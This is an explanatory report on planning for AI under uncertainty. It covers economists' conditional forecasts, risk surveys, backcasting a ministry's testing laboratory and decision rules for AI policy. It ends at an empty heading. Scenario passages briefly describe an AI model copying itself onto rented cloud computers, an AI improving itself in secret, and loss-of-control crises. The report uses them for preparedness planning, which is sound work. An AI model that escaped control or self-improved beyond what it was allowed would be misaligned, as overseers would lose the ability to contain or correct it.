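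The changes forecast under rapid progress are large but not unprecedented. US growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, annual labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in the late 1930s. AI specialists expected faster growth under rapid progress than the economists did, with a median forecast of 5.3% a year for 2045–2049. The figure of around 4% in the paper's abstract combines both groups' forecasts.

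Economists expected unemployment in both 2030 and 2050 to be only 6% under rapid progress, compared with 5% overall. In their forecasts, most people who lose work to AI stop looking for another job, so the unemployment rate no longer counts them. The ministry's question also misses these people, and the forecasts suggest this is a serious omission. The minister could add a second question about how many office workers leave the labour force.

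The economists were also more divided than the medians show. About a quarter expected growth of at least 5% a year in 2025–2029 if progress was rapid. In the same scenario, this group's median forecast for participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% for the other economists. A plan based on the overall median of 55% would not fit either group's forecast.

### Where the uncertainty lies

Karger and colleagues used these forecasts to examine whether people are uncertain mainly about how capable AI will become or about what it will do to the economy. They measured the spread of possible outcomes as a variance and split it into parts. One part comes from differences between scenarios and would disappear if everyone knew which scenario was coming. The rest would remain, because each economist is unsure what would happen within a scenario and because economists disagree with one another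 about it.

| Economists' forecast for 2050 | Differences between scenarios | Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 5% | 75% | 19% |
| Participation | 4% | 57% | 40% |
| Wealth share | 2% | 79% | 19% |

The first column is small because the economists' scenarios overlap so much. With two scenarios, the variance between them is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², where *p* is the probability of rapid progress and *d* is the gap between the expected outcomes. For growth in 2025–2029, *p* is 0.14 and *d* is about one percentage point, which gives 0.12. The total variance is about 2.2, so knowing the scenario would remove only about 5% of it. If the probability of rapid progress were 50%, the share would still be about 8%.

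Changing the formula's inputs has a similar result. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who took part, answered equivalent questions in February 2026 and gave rapid progress a 49% chance and slow progress 3%. Combining those probabilities with the economists' conditional forecasts raises expected growth in 2045–2049 only to about 3.1%. Keeping the economists' probabilities but assuming 30% growth under rapid progress raises it to 6.3%.

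Tom Cunningham has argued the opposite, that forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compares published forecasts, whose authors may have had very different kinds of AI in mind. The survey gave everyone the same three descriptions, which better separates disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics. But two respondents who both assumed rapid progress could still have pictured different AI, one barely meeting the description and the other far exceeding it, and the calculation would count their disagreement as economic. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because the written explanations suggest that respondents understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

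A bigger reason for caution is that the calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, because respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and overall. Any difference between slow and moderate AI progress therefore counts as uncertainty within a scenario. Variance within the combined scenario makes up about 79% of the total variance in participation in 2050, compared with about 18% from within the rapid scenario. Much of the uncertainty must be about ordinary matters, such as immigration and ageing. The abstract attributes expert disagreement mainly to the effects of "highly capable AI systems", which goes further than these figures justify.

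Still, the result is a good reason to fund more research on how employers adopt AI and what happens to the workers they replace, because most of the economists' uncertainty would remain even with better forecasts of AI's abilities. Researchers could start studying adoption now at firms that already have capable systems.

In the ministry's example, such a study could settle the decision. If it showed that employers with capable AI would replace their staff, the full 25% probability of fast progress would go to *fast replacement*, and the chance of heavy job losses would rise from 19.5% to 26%. If it showed that they would keep their staff, the chance would fall to about 10%. Learning whether fast progress was coming would help even more, since the chance would become 54% if it was and 8% if it wasn't, but research is unlikely to establish that by the minister's deadline. A question that accounts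 for a small share of the variance can therefore still matter greatly when a decision depends on a threshold.

### Which policies respondents favoured

The survey also described six policies in detail, including how the government would pay for each.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Economists' predicted effect on participation in 2030, overall | The same, under rapid progress |
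|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 points | +1 point |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% | None | None |
| A large federal programme to advance AI | 55.8% | 44.6% | None | None |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 points | −2 points |
| A tax on AI's electricity use | 30.5% | 55.2% | None | None |
| A guaranteed job for any adult | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 point | +2 points |

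Respondents predicted each policy's effects by scenario but said only once, without assuming any scenario, whether they supported it, so the study can't show whether rapid progress would change their minds. Under rapid progress, economists expected retraining to keep an extra 2.76 million people in the labour force, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Some doubted that retraining could keep up if AI advanced faster than people could learn.

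Predicted effects don't explain the economists' preferences. They expected the job guarantee to raise participation most but supported it least, often because they thought the jobs would be unproductive. They backed better unemployment insurance although they expected it to change neither growth nor participation. The minister's scheme resembles a combination of their two favourite policies, but its main purpose is to limit workers' losses, which the survey did not measure. Karger and colleagues cite a study which found that an American programme for workers displaced by trade raised their cumulative earnings by more than $18,000. That makes the minister's assumed benefit of $10,000 per worker look plausible, at least while workers have other jobs to move into.

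### Forecasts of major harms

The foundation needs similar forecasts of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026. The survey used slow and rapid scenarios much like those in the economic study. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
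|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute summarises the catastrophe forecasts as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. The increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold, but ratios between such small probabilities are unreliable, given how strongly the answer format affected the 2023 estimates of extinction risk.

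The experts also thought rapid progress would threaten democracy. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian, and the median expert expected the number to stay about the same through 2040. Under rapid progress, though, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that it would reach four or more.

Smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, there is a 25% chance that the first comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, around the time the foundation's specialists would finish training.

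These forecasts show when harm is more likely, but not how much the foundation's money could reduce it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks, both if current practice continued and if people took pragmatic steps to reduce them. The experts expected those steps to make harm less severe, but still put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for every risk, and above 10% for five of them, including weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment. These probabilities are not comparable with the panel's, because the threshold for catastrophe was far lower. A summary of the study, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, gives one version of the threshold as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

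### If something happens, and if someone causes it

A forecast of what will follow if something happens can differ from a forecast of what will follow if someone makes it happen. Rapid AI progress is more likely in a world with heavy investment and no major war over the supply of chips. Some of the extra growth that economists expect under rapid progress may therefore come from peace and investment, and a government would not get that part just by speeding up AI. Similarly, Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050, based on a comparison of labor force participation under rapid and slow progress, but they warn that those two worlds probably differ in more than AI.

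The mistake can be large. In an example with 100 possible futures, 25 begin with a wave of early layoffs. Heavy job losses follow in 60% of those 25 and in 4% of the other 75. A ministry watching for layoffs builds its scheme in 20 of the 25 futures and in 15 of the 75. Even if the scheme has no effect on job losses, the chance of heavy losses is 36% in the futures where the ministry builds it and 8% where it doesn't, so a careless reader would conclude that the scheme destroys jobs.

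Planners can reduce this problem by telling forecasters why the action happens. In the policy questions, Karger and colleagues asked respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation, ignoring the political and other conditions that might lead to it. A ministry could likewise ask forecasters what would happen if it chose at random whether to build the scheme.

Respondents may also fail to imagine the assumed world fully. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI outperforms bookkeepers, schedulers and paralegals, yet economists expected business and analytical jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, almost the same share as in 2025. Assuming rapid progress also made no statistically significant difference to how they ranked occupations by expected job growth to 2030. Slow adoption could explain some of this, especially in the 2030 rankings. But respondents also often departed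 from the scenario, most commonly by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics than it described.

It is also hard to check which forecasters were right. If rapid progress has a 14% chance of happening, there is an 86% chance that nobody can ever score the forecasts that assume it. If it does happen, there will be only one outcome to compare them with, and the 2050 forecasts can't be checked for more than 20 years. The survey included questions that can be scored sooner, such as the unemployment rate in March 2026, but skill at those is weak evidence of skill at predicting an economy full of AI systems that do clerical work better than people.

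Conditional forecasts may stay useful when timelines change. In a shorter version of the survey, which the panel answered in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the main study. The two surveys' median forecasts of growth under rapid progress differed much less, at 3.0% and 3.3% for 2025–2029. A planner who now expects faster progress can change the probabilities in the formula and keep the conditional forecasts until better evidence is available.

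### Whether economists underestimate rapid progress

Critics doubt that growth would rise only to 3.5% if AI and robots could outperform the best human workers. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe a debate that ranges from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, to people who think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. The case for explosive growth is that AI could do both production and research. Its output would pay for more chips and robots, which would raise output further and speed up the invention of better ones, so growth would keep accelerating.

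The economists mainly reply that an economy takes time to absorb new technology, as it did with electricity, cars and personal computers. Firms must reorganise, power stations and data centres take years to build, and regulators may keep people in some jobs. Work that AI cannot do, or is not allowed to do, would also hold back the rest of the economy. Several respondents added that mass job losses could cause unrest and reduce growth. Even the AI specialists' median growth forecast of 5.3% is far below 30%, although they gave a 10% chance of growth above about 9%.

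This reply is convincing for 2030 but much less so for 2050, because in the rapid scenario firms would have had 20 years to adopt AI that was already better than their staff. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently, and that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations. A foundation planning for the 2040s should also test its choices against much faster growth and larger job losses than the economists' medians. The economists' caution deserves more weight in the minister's decision, which concerns 2029 and 2030, when delays in adoption are most likely to matter.

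## Working backwards from a future to the steps it requires

From the conditional forecasts, the minister knows roughly how many office workers could lose their jobs in each scenario. The minister doesn't yet know what the government must have in place by then, or when work on it has to start. Backcasting answers both questions by moving from the future to the present one step at a time:

1. Describe the end state precisely enough for someone to check whether it has come about, and give it a date.
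2. Ask what must be true just before it.
3. Ask the same about each answer until the chain reaches something that somebody could do now.
4. Write down who controls each step.
5. Estimate each step's lead time.
6. Subtract the lead time from the date when the step must be complete. This gives the latest start date.

The end state needs to be as precise as a forecasting question, because "AI is safe in 2031" is too vague for anyone to work out what must be true in 2030. Most end states have several preconditions, so working backwards produces several sequences of steps, and the one that must start earliest determines when the whole plan must start.

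### A chain for the ministry

Suppose the minister wants independent testing of the strongest AI models to be working in 2031. Without it, the ministry must rely on developers' claims about how much office work their models can do. In the middle scenario, AI passes the office-work test in 2036, so a laboratory working in 2031 would give the ministry five years to track AI's progress toward that point.

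The ministry defines "work" to mean that, from 1 January 2031, a public laboratory can test any model that a developer wants to sell to the country's large employers. The laboratory must be able to test it on office tasks the developer has never seen and publish the results within 30 days. The table lists the steps this requires, working backwards from that date. The lead times are invented.

| What must be true | By | Who controls it | Lead time | Latest start |
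|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials have shown that two teams testing the same model get the same results | January 2031 | The laboratory | 12 months | January 2030 |
| Employers have supplied enough secret tasks | January 2030 | Employers | 12 months | January 2029 |
| Thirty trained testers are in post | January 2030 | The laboratory | 24 months | January 2028 |
| The law makes developers hand over models before selling them | January 2030 | Parliament | 30 months | July 2027 |
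| The laboratory has a director, a building and computers | January 2028 | The ministry | 9 months | April 2027 |
| The budget includes the laboratory | April 2027 | The minister and the finance ministry | One decision a year | 31 December 2026 |

The longest branch, which covers the laboratory, its testers and the trials, takes 45 months, so work must start by April 2027. But the government sets its budget only once a year, so the decision has to be made this month. If the minister misses this budget, the money won't arrive until January 2028 and the testing won't be working until October 2031, nine months late.

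The table also shows that hiring experienced testers who need only one year of training would save just three months, because the law would then set the deadline. The foundation's specialists could not fill these posts, since they would finish training in January 2031, a year after the trials have to begin.

### What a spread of dates does to deadlines

The ministry chose 2031, but AI may pass the office-work test well before or after that. With a probability distribution in place of a single date, the calculation becomes:

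chance of being ready in time = 1 − chance that transformative AI arrives by (start date + lead time)

A measure that takes five years and begins at the end of 2026 will be ready at the end of 2031. The pooled chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030 is 23%, and it rises by about four percentage points a year after that, to about 27% by the end of 2031. The measure therefore has about a 73% chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives. Starting two years later lowers that chance to about 65%.

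A planner who used only the pooled median, 2038, would see this differently. Delay would seem to cost nothing until 2033 and everything after that. With the full distribution, each year of delay costs a few percentage points, and no date is either safe or hopeless. The planner can also decide how much risk to accept and calculate the deadline from that:

| Chance of being ready in time | Date the measure must be ready | Latest start for a five-year measure |
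|---|---|---|
| 80% | Mid-2030 | Mid-2025 |
| 70% | August 2032 | August 2027 |
| 60% | Early 2035 | Early 2030 |
| 50% | August 2038 | August 2033 |

The first row assumes that the pooled chance rises evenly from zero at the end of 2026. A ministry that insists on an 80% chance has already missed its date. It can accept a lower chance or find a quicker version of the measure, since cutting a year from the lead time has the same effect as starting a year earlier. The ministry and the foundation agreed to test a 40% chance for the fast scenario instead of 25%, which lowers the 73% and 65% to about 57% and 51%.

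Ord made the same kind of calculation about his own work. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's future, he thought transformative AI was too close for another book to be worth writing. In *Broad Timelines*, he now considers that argument weaker than it seemed. A book takes about five years to have an effect, counting planning, the contract, writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for readers to respond. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time.

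The 80% figure applies to work that delivers its benefits all at once. Many measures deliver them gradually and lose more of their value. If a measure begun now takes five years to prepare and then delivers its benefits evenly over the next ten, it keeps only about 55% of its value under the pooled forecast, because AI may arrive partway through those ten years.

Starting more long measures does not help if transformative AI arrives in 2029, because every measure that needs five years will be late. The ministry therefore also needs a measure it can put in place quickly. For example, it could pay a larger country's testing institute to test models on the ministry's office tasks from 2027, even if the institute had access only to models already on sale.

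### Working back from futures people want

The ministry's chain is much narrower than most real backcasting exercises, which tend to start from a picture of a whole society. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They worked in two groups, each with its own hopeful picture of 2045. In *Rising Choir*, an AI tool gathers public opinion and lets billions of people take part directly in political decisions. In *The Singularis*, AI-enhanced people live in harmony with unenhanced people.

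Each group imagined having written a best-selling book in 2045 about how this future came about, and a journalist interviewed the supposed authors. Over lunch, participants heard three cases from history: technologies that displaced workers, investment booms and crashes, and monopolies. The groups then reworked their accounts.

In the morning the groups mostly disputed the scenarios, but the *Singularis* group found a route to its scenario, in which patients ask for AI implants to treat chronic diseases, regulators approve them, and treatment gradually turns into enhancement. After lunch the discussion broadened to how institutions, regulation and research funding would have to change. Participants called for more flexible regulation, more technical expertise in government, new ways to deal with monopolies, and international cooperation.

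Those proposals are sensible, but they have no dates or responsible bodies, and people could have made them without imagining 2045. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped broaden the discussion. They did not test this formally, and the participants' practice that morning may also have broadened the afternoon's discussion. For future workshops, they recommend comparing groups that hear the historical cases with groups that don't. They would also let participants write their own scenarios, to bring in more perspectives and give people a greater sense of ownership.

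In a Hungarian study, *Entangled AI* (Köves, Feher and colleagues, 2024), the participants wrote the future themselves. Sixteen experts from business, universities, civil society and the media took part in two one-day workshops in the summer of 2022. On the first day they described an ideal 2060. On the second they set goals in four areas and proposed steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025. The researchers call the resulting future "Entangled AI". In it, AI, people, society and nature depend on one another, and AI supports the balance among them.

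The researchers then mapped which factors the experts had said influenced others. They treated a factor as a precondition if it influenced others but nothing on the map influenced it. These preconditions included human control over the direction of AI, open-source development, public participation in decisions and rewards for useful work that is now unpaid. This is a good way to find the start of a causal chain in a long discussion, though a factor can also appear to be a starting point because nobody had time to discuss its causes.

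Köves and colleagues recommend that policymakers use backcasting regularly and discuss technology together with its social effects. They acknowledge that all the participants were white, all but one were men, and none mentioned EU regulation, though they all lived under it. The timetable is also a problem for planners, because the steps jump from 2025, which has passed, to 2040. According to the pooled forecast, transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive before 2040.

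A third exercise included futures that nobody would want and put numbers on the steps. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, reports on two days that Metaculus organised with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. About 20 forecasters and specialists considered four versions of 2030:

- Society has agreed on a lasting limit to AI's abilities and enforces it.
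- An international body controls the only superintelligent system.
- People have handed their decisions to many competing AI systems, and the human population is falling without most people knowing.
- A company has secretly let an AI improve itself, and humanity is extinct.

The specialists listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each future. The organisers matched possible policies to the top 20 or so, and the participants forecast whether governments would adopt the policies and what would follow if they did.

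The most promising policy was to stop AI models from calling themselves through their APIs. Participants put the chance that AI agents would improve their own supporting software at 90% without this restriction and 67% with it. Adding export controls on powerful models lowered the estimate to 60%. But participants gave the API restriction only a 7% chance of being adopted by 2027. A campaign that raised that chance to 17% would lower the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 percentage points, assuming the restriction causes the whole 23-point difference.

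Participants also thought that limits on computing power by 2025 had a 30% chance, rather than 10%, if a moderate AI disaster came first. This is perhaps the most useful result for a planner working backwards, because it gives the foundation a reason to pay for draft laws before they have any prospect of passing.

Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Aldred warns readers not to treat the forecasts as authoritative. It is also too late to reach one of the four futures. It depended on an agreement to hold AI at roughly the level of GPT-5, and companies have since released much stronger models.

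The exercise in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Kyosovska, Mizsei and colleagues, 2025) may be a closer model for a labour ministry. It involved 21 experts and worked back from two European futures for 2045, one with fast automation and global coordination and the other with slower, government-led innovation in a divided world. It also linked these global conditions to changes in the workplace.

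### Working back from a crisis

People who cannot agree on a future they want may still agree on what a government should be able to do in an emergency. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, adapt a method from defence planning that starts from this idea. A capability here is something a government can do, not something an AI can do. They argue that preparing for the most likely crisis is a poor strategy. Influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations failed against COVID-19 because they did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

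For each crisis, officials ask practical questions. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, who would notice? Which agency would take charge, and what legal power would it need to have the computers shut down? Officials can answer these questions without agreeing on how likely the crisis is.

Mengesha and colleagues cover four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and biological and cyber threats that AI makes possible. For each kind, they chose three features with two values each and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyber threats, the features are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI, and whether it acts without human approval. Fixing the features first stops planners from collecting many versions of the crisis they already worry about. The US government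 once used 15 national planning scenarios, and 12 of them concerned terrorism.

They derived the capabilities by pairing actions with things a government might need to act on, such as computing power, AI models or systems already in use. This gave 65 capabilities, such as containing an AI system that companies have already deployed. For each capability in each scenario, the raters recorded whether the crisis would create a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also scored how much the capability would help and how much damage it would do.

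The capabilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries recurred across the scenarios and ranked highest under nearly every way of setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, containing deployed systems qualified in 32% of scenarios and mobilising institutions in only 4%.

In most cases a government could not improvise the capabilities it needed. The gap was largest for loss of control and concentration of power, because existing agencies already deal with some biological and cyber emergencies. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable at once, so a government with 11 of them might do no better than one with none. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend two cheap steps: choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance,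 and checking the government's working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators.

Mengesha and colleagues make clear that these results are provisional. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves. Their scenarios also fit the UK's *Take-Off* much better than its *Slow Burn*. The ratings may favour coordination, because raters had to assume that whatever a capability hands over to is already in place, and therefore that there was something to coordinate. The recommendation to name a lead institution doesn't depend heavily on the ratings, though, because it costs little and somebody would have to lead in any crisis.

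The minister can do a small version of this exercise. The ministry would need to identify people who had lost their income and pay them within weeks, whether the cause was mass replacement of office staff, an ordinary recession or a cyberattack that stopped companies from paying wages. The method doesn't show when to start building that ability, so the ministry would still have to add lead times and start dates.

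### Theories of victory

A *theory of victory* is the hopeful counterpart to a crisis scenario. Convergence Analysis, which takes the term from military strategy, divides it into an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame is a lasting state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible and people can still change course. The strategy must be plausible and give people something to do. A theory that relies on AI progress hitting a permanent technical barrier by chance doesn't qualify, because nobody can act on it.

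"Lasting" is a demanding requirement. Convergence Analysis points out that a 1% risk each year adds up to about 63% over a century. As an example of a sufficient standard, it suggests an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The lower end of that range looks too lenient, because if the risk is constant, an expected time to failure of 500 years still means an 18% chance of failure each century.

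Convergence Analysis discusses three theories without choosing among them:

- **A moratorium:** countries agree to stop AI development beyond a certain point. This would take unprecedented coordination and tight control over computing power.
- **An "AI leviathan":** one well-controlled AI, or an agency that uses it, enforces safety on everyone else. Mistakes in its design could be permanent.
- **Defensive acceleration:** governments and companies develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. It can be hard to tell in advance which is which, and companies have little incentive to try.

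Similar proposals followed the invention of nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein wanted a world government. Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to impose disarmament, by war if necessary. Neither happened, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Convergence Analysis does not count deterrence as a victory, because it depends on leaders behaving rationally. Even so, the world avoided nuclear war without either plan, which is a reason not to rely entirely on one theory.

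Which theory looks best also depends on the scenario. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds international cooperation most effective if AI takes longer to arrive and is fairly easy to make safe. A moratorium may become necessary if safety proves very hard or time is extremely short, but it is the least viable of the strategies the paper considers. An organisation could therefore hold several theories and decide in advance which conditions would make it switch from one to another.

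Working backwards from several theories can reveal early steps that they share. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine theories of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI. Better cybersecurity at AI companies helps in almost all of them. A larger American lead over China is much less valuable in those that rely on a balance of power. The foundation could fund security research without deciding which theory is right, but it would have to decide that before funding work to extend the American lead.

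### Where the chain breaks

Backcasting starts by assuming that the end state has come about, so it can produce a detailed route to an impossible future. In *Rising Choir*, the world economy grows twentyfold by 2045. That requires growth of about 15% a year from 2024, which the workshop participants doubted.

The ministry can check its goal by working forwards through the steps. Suppose employers supply their tasks without trouble, and the minister gives the budget a 90% chance, the laboratory 80%, the testers 70%, the law 60% and the trials 80%, assuming each time that the earlier steps succeed. The chance that testing works on time is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 24%, so the plan will probably be late even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

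Part of the trouble is that the ministry has treated a law as necessary when it is only one way to get the access to models that testing requires. The government could instead refuse to buy untested models for the public service, and developers who wanted those contracts would provide access. If this had a 70% chance of working where the law failed, the chance of getting access would rise from 60% to 88%, and the chance of success overall from 24% to about 35%.

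To find such alternatives, a planner can ask for each step whether the end state could still come about if that step failed. The real exercises might have benefited from this check. The Hungarian experts considered open-source development a precondition of a good future. At the Metaculus workshop, one of the favoured policies would have banned anyone in the United States from publishing the most powerful models. Each group may have found a workable route, but the two steps are unlikely to both be necessary.

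Some steps have no one to carry them out. The Hungarian vision requires the profit motive to lose its dominance, which no ministry or company is in a position to bring about. Responding to serious AI incidents can seem to be someone's responsibility, because laws in the EU and California now require AI developers to report them. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, these laws rest on the assumption that whoever receives the report can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage. They also find that no UK body is responsible for working out what the whole government must be able to do in an AI crisis.

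The ministry's table has a similar gap. Parliament can pass the law, but a foreign developer can then refuse to sell to a country of 10 million workers. And if the laboratory publishes an alarming result in 2031, nobody has a duty to act on it. The minister should add a step for acting on such a result, and name who is responsible for it, before asking for the money.

Finally, a route written backwards tends to look inevitable, as history does once people know how it ended. People writing an imaginary best-seller from 2045 have to explain why things went well, so they have little reason to describe the points where things could have gone badly. Lempert and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking which surprises had helped or hindered. They could also have had a second group write the book about why the same plan failed.

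Another safeguard is to ask people who didn't write the steps how likely they are. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that publishes hopeful AI scenarios, turned key milestones from two of them into public forecasting questions on Metaculus. The ministry could likewise ask forecasters whether parliament will pass the testing law in time for January 2030. If outside forecasters gave it a 20% chance instead of the minister's 60%, the ministry would do better to start with the purchasing rule.

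## Choosing a policy when the scenarios disagree

The minister's cabinet must also decide how to govern the most powerful AI systems, a larger question than the testing laboratory. A law that prevents serious harm if those systems arrive in 2029 may only raise costs if they don't arrive before 2045. Ministers who agree on the scenarios and their probabilities can still disagree about such a law, because they differ in how they weigh a good result in one future against a bad result in another.

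### Three rules and one table

The cabinet has three options. It can build general capacity by hiring technical experts, setting up the laboratory and writing emergency plans, without restricting anyone yet. It can pass strict early rules that require developers to have a licence to sell a powerful model. Or it can wait for better evidence.

The table gives each option an invented score in each scenario, measuring the benefit to the public after costs.

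| Option | Fast (25%) | Middle (45%) | Slow (30%) | Expected value | Largest regret | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capacity | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Strict early rules | 120 | 60 | 0 | 57 | 80 | 0 |
| Waiting | −50 | 55 | 80 | 36 | 170 | −50 |

The first decision rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected value*, which is its average score weighted by probability. For early rules that is 0.25 × 120 + 0.45 × 60 + 0.30 × 0 = 57, the highest of the three options.

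The second rule is to make the largest regret as small as possible. *Lecture 04* (2025), a set of course slides that adapts a formula from Lempert and Collins (2007), defines regret for one option in one scenario:

regret = value of the best option in that scenario − value of this option

If AI progress is slow, waiting scores 80 and early rules score zero, so a cabinet that passed the rules has a regret of 80. Passing them leads to zero regret in the other two scenarios. Building general capacity scores 70 less than early rules in the fast scenario, and its regret is no higher in any other scenario. A cabinet that wants to minimize its largest possible regret therefore builds general capacity.

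The third rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Capacity wins again, since it scores 50 whatever happens.

Which policy has the highest expected value depends on the probability of fast progress. If the middle scenario stays at 45%, early rules are best only when that probability is above about 19%. Capacity is best between about 14% and 19%, and waiting is best below 14%. The three forecasters' pooled probability was 23%, but it fell to 19% when forecaster C, who doubts that progress will be fast, got half the weight. With that weighting, early rules score about 49 and capacity 50. Ministers who disagree about the licensing law may therefore be disagreeing about how much to trust forecaster C.

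The other two rules ignore probability, which can be a strength or a serious fault. The minister's choice about the support scheme shows the fault. Building now costs $400 million more than waiting and saves workers $2 billion if heavy job losses occur. At the forecast chance of 19.5%, the expected benefit is $390 million, so waiting is better by only $10 million. Under the regret rule, building is clearly better, because waiting could forgo $1.6 billion while building could waste only $400 million. The rule would give the same answer if the chance of heavy losses were 2% and the expected benefit only $40 million.

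Expected value suits a government that has some reason to trust its probabilities and makes many choices of similar size, so that good and bad luck tend to even out. The worst case deserves more weight when nobody could recover from it. Regret is most useful as a warning. A regret of 170 for waiting means that waiting could go badly wrong in a future the cabinet gives a one-in-four chance.

### Running the options through many futures

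Three scenarios are few enough to work through by hand, but they leave out most of what could happen. *Robust decision making* is a method for testing options against hundreds or thousands of futures. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when they worked separately at RAND on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. They call an action robust if it seems likely to meet the decision-maker's goals reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, whatever future comes.

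Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this with planning for a single best-estimate future. The method has four steps:

1. Write down the options, the goals and the things nobody can predict.
2. Use a computer to work out how each option performs under many combinations of those unknowns.
3. Look for what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
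4. Redesign the option to deal with that weakness, and run it again.

In the third step, planners ask "What would have to be true for this plan to fail?" instead of "What will happen?" Experts can often agree on what would make a plan fail even when they disagree about what will happen.

The cabinet can do a small version of this analysis with the table. Early rules have a lower expected value than capacity if the fast scenario has less than a 19% chance. If the chance is 25%, the same is true when their score in that scenario falls from 120 to below 92. That could happen if foreign developers ignored the licensing law, which is a real possibility for a country with 10 million workers. The case for early rules therefore depends on both the speed of AI progress and whether foreign developers follow the law, and the cabinet has probably discussed only the first.

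One possible redesign is to pass the law now but delay the licensing requirement until independent testers find that a model has reached a stated level of ability. Suppose this standby law scores only 100 in the fast scenario, because it takes effect a little late, 60 in the middle one and 40 in the slow one. Its expected value is 64 and its largest regret is 40, both better than any of the original options. Capacity still has the better worst case, at 50. The standby law fails if the testers don't detect in time that a model has reached the stated level, so the cabinet would need the laboratory as well.

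Lempert has continued to develop the method for climate policy, and *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) presents it as a way to compare options across several objectives as well as several scenarios. That matters for AI because a single score hides disputes about values. One minister may score early rules at 120 because they prevent disasters, while another scores them at 40 because they entrench the largest companies. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert 2025) adds that experts should work out robust solutions with decision-makers and the public, and use several models instead of looking for the right one.

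Applications to AI have so far used the idea more than the computation. The proposal *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes existing models of AI scenarios as much more illustrative than comprehensive, and mostly about broad strategy. The crisis-planning ratings by Mengesha and colleagues are closer to the computational approach, but people made them by hand.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework that public bodies could use whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. They would sort each use of AI by the type of risk, how sensitive the sector is and whether they could reverse an error. They would also set conditions in advance for tightening access or suspending a system, and review everything every three or six months. Xavier doesn't test whether the framework works better than ordinary regulation.

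AI planners lack a trusted model of how policies lead to outcomes. A water utility can simulate how its reservoirs would cope with thousands of combinations of rainfall and demand because engineers largely agree on how reservoirs fill and empty. Nobody has an equally trusted model of how a licensing law changes what AI companies do. A computer could run the cabinet's options through 10,000 futures, but the results would be only as good as the invented scores. The search for weak points is still worthwhile because it shows which assumptions matter most.

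### Measures that pay in every scenario

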